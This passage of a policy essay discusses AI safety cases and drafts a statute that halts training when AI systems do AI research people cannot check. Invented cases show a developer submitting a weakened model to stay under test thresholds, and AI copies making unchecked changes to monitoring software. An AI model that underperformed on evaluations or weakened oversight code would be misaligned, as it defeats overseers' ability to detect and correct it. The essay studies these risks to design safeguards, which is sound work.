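A safety case can also fail completely. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. They missed the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft. An independent adviser had also been involved, so involving an outsider doesn't guarantee that a safety case is sound.

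In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, partly to complement its safety cases, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from one of them, Apollo Research, will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards and that the company could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so.

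Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge of access equal to an employee's.

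These are gains in openness, but OpenAI's leaders keep the vetoes, and "safe enough" is no more precise than "sufficient safeguards". thezvi doubts that following every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and worries that a list of risks to cover will leave some out. A safety case therefore has the same weakness as any broad standard that a developer applies to itself. It would work much better with an outside judge and a few results that everyone agrees must stop the run.

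A threshold can also determine when a company must make a safety case. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November works this way, and the draft below applies it to automated research. Only models that have shown some sign of danger then need the full argument, so the outside judge has fewer cases to read and more time for each.

### A complete draft

The illustrative text below keeps the two conditions from the earlier rewrite of OpenAI's threshold, and every number in it is open to argument.

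> 1. A company that spends more than $1 billion a year on training AI models must not let AI systems carry out AI research that people cannot adequately check. This text covers every version of every model the company has, released or not.
>
> 2. The company crosses the red line if (a) on the first day of any month, its best model scores at least 32 points higher on the 2027 edition of the Index than its best model of twelve months earlier, or (b) any of its models completes 15 or more of the Evaluator's 30 research projects. Annex A sets the test conditions. The cause of an improvement does not matter.
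>
> 3. The company reaches the early-warning level at a gain of 20 points or 8 completed projects. The Evaluator then repeats the project test every month instead of every quarter, and may read the company's records of how staff use its models. Within 30 days the company must submit a plan for the safeguards in Annex B.
>
> 4. The company also crosses the red line if the Evaluator finds, with published reasons, that it is breaching clause 1. A score close to a condition in clause 2 is not enough for this finding. The company must report facts that suggest a breach within 72 hours of learning them, and any employee may report them directly. The Evaluator may inspect whatever records it needs to check a report. Within 180 days of a finding, the Evaluator must add a condition to clause 2 that covers the case, or explain why it cannot.
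>
> 5. The regulator appoints the Evaluator and pays it from a levy on all covered companies. The Evaluator's staff may not work for a covered company within two years before or after their service. The company may appeal to a court, but must comply in the meantime.
>
> 6. Within 24 hours of a finding that it has crossed the red line, the company must stop training the model and any successor, and limit the model's use to the safety tests in Annex C. It may resume when the Evaluator accepts a safety case showing that it meets clause 1 and has the safeguards in Annex B. The Evaluator must answer within 60 days. Its acceptance lapses if an assumption stated in the case proves false.
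>
> 7. The Evaluator may make a condition stricter at once, with published reasons. To loosen one, it must publish its reasons, give twelve months' notice and obtain the legislature's approval.

Clause 1 is the general ban, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it depends on whether people can check the research rather than on anyone's intentions. Clause 4 adds the exporter's duty to report and requires the Evaluator to turn its broad findings into precise conditions, as the convention's members did with the Novichoks.

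Much of clause 5 follows *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which recommends cooling-off periods in both directions and urges research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The last sentence of clause 6 comes from the paper's recommendation that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse when an important one fails. An Evaluator cannot yet rule out significant deception by the company, because only the highest of the paper's four levels of assurance would allow that, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level.

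The early-warning level resembles the "pre-hazard" thresholds in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy that begins with cheap, preliminary tests. How much warning it gives depends on the pace. With a baseline of 16 points a year and a sudden acceleration after a normal period, the monthly index checks would give these dates:

| New pace | Early warning | Red line | Time to prepare |
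|---|---|---|---|
| Twice normal | Month 3 | Month 12 | 9 months |
| Three times normal | Month 2 | Month 6 | 4 months |
| Five times normal | Month 1 | Month 3 | 2 months |

The plan is due within 30 days because the company has the least time when it needs time most. A level as low as 20 points will produce false alarms. Claude Mythos Preview, with a gain of 23, would have reached it. But a false alarm requires only a plan and some extra tests, and most of the plan would be useful later anyway.

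### Three invented models

| Model | Gain on the Index in twelve months | Projects completed | Which clause catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 41 points | 22 of 30 | Clause 2, on both conditions |
| Birch | 30 points | 13 of 30 | Clause 3, then clause 2 |
| Cedar | 15 points | 5 of 30 | Clause 4 |

#### Alder, clearly over the line

The Evaluator tests Alder and issues its finding on 3 July. By 4 July the company has stopped training Alder and taken it away from its researchers. The company objects that half the gain on the Index came from new chips, but under the text the cause doesn't matter, and Alder's 22 projects would meet the trigger even without the Index.

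The company submits a safety case in September, and the Evaluator has until November to respond. A four-month halt would be very expensive. A company that had built its safeguards after the early warning could submit its case in July and perhaps restart in August, so the draft rewards preparation. It does little about an overly cautious Evaluator. The company can go to court, but judges may be reluctant to overrule specialists on whether an AI system is safe.

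#### Birch, built to stay just under

Birch's developer knows the limit is 15 projects. For each test, it submits a version without the final round of training in research skills, and this version completes 13. That is above the early-warning level of 8, so the Evaluator can read the company's records. It finds that researchers have been using a better version, which finishes projects of the same length as those in the test. Clause 1 covers every version, so the Evaluator tests that one too. It completes 19, and the company has to stop.

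If there is no better version, and the developer simply chose to stop improving Birch's research skills, it has obeyed the red line, though the early-warning duties continue. The Evaluator may not use clause 4 just because 13 is close to 15, since companies could never plan around a number if officials could treat nearby scores as violations.

The monthly tests also make it harder for a model to stay under the limit by luck. A model with a 50 percent chance of completing each project has a 43 percent chance of completing fewer than 15 in one test, but only an 8 percent chance of doing so in three tests in a row, if the attempts are independent. But repeated testing causes more false alarms. A model that succeeds 40 percent of the time has an 18 percent chance of reaching 15 in a single test, and a 44 percent chance of reaching it at least once in three. A drafter who finds that false alarm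 rate too high could require two results of 15 or more, or add projects to each test.

#### Cedar, dangerous in a way nobody listed

Cedar is a mediocre researcher, and its scores don't reach the early-warning level. But it is cheap to run, so the company runs 50,000 copies at once, each making small improvements to the software that trains and monitors the next model. Together they make 60,000 changes a week. The company's 40 engineers can each properly review about 50 a week, so people check roughly 3 percent of the changes. Other copies of Cedar write the tests for the rest.

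Condition (b) misses this because it tests one copy on one project at a time. Condition (a) may catch it, but only once the next model scores much higher. By then, unchecked changes may have weakened the software that monitors that model.

An engineer reports the figures. The Evaluator inspects the records, finds that people can't adequately check the work, and publishes its reasons. The company replies that automated tests are normal in software development and that no firm reads every line. The argument is reasonable, and another Evaluator might have accepted it if people had written the tests. A broad duty creates disputes like this, but here someone other than the company settles it.

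Within 180 days the Evaluator adds a condition (c). A company now crosses the line unless people review at least a fifth, chosen at random, of the changes that AI systems make to its training or monitoring software. Companies will probably look for ways around that as well, such as bundling a hundred changes into one, but clause 1 will still cover any that do.

If nobody had reported the figures, the draft would have missed Cedar. An early-warning level based on scores doesn't give the Evaluator access to the records of a company whose scores are low, and the Evaluator can't investigate something it has never heard of. A drafter could let the Evaluator inspect records at random, but companies would resist because the records contain their most valuable secrets. Without random inspections, clause 4 depends on an engineer who is willing to report an employer, so the draft should also forbid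 the company from punishing anyone who does.
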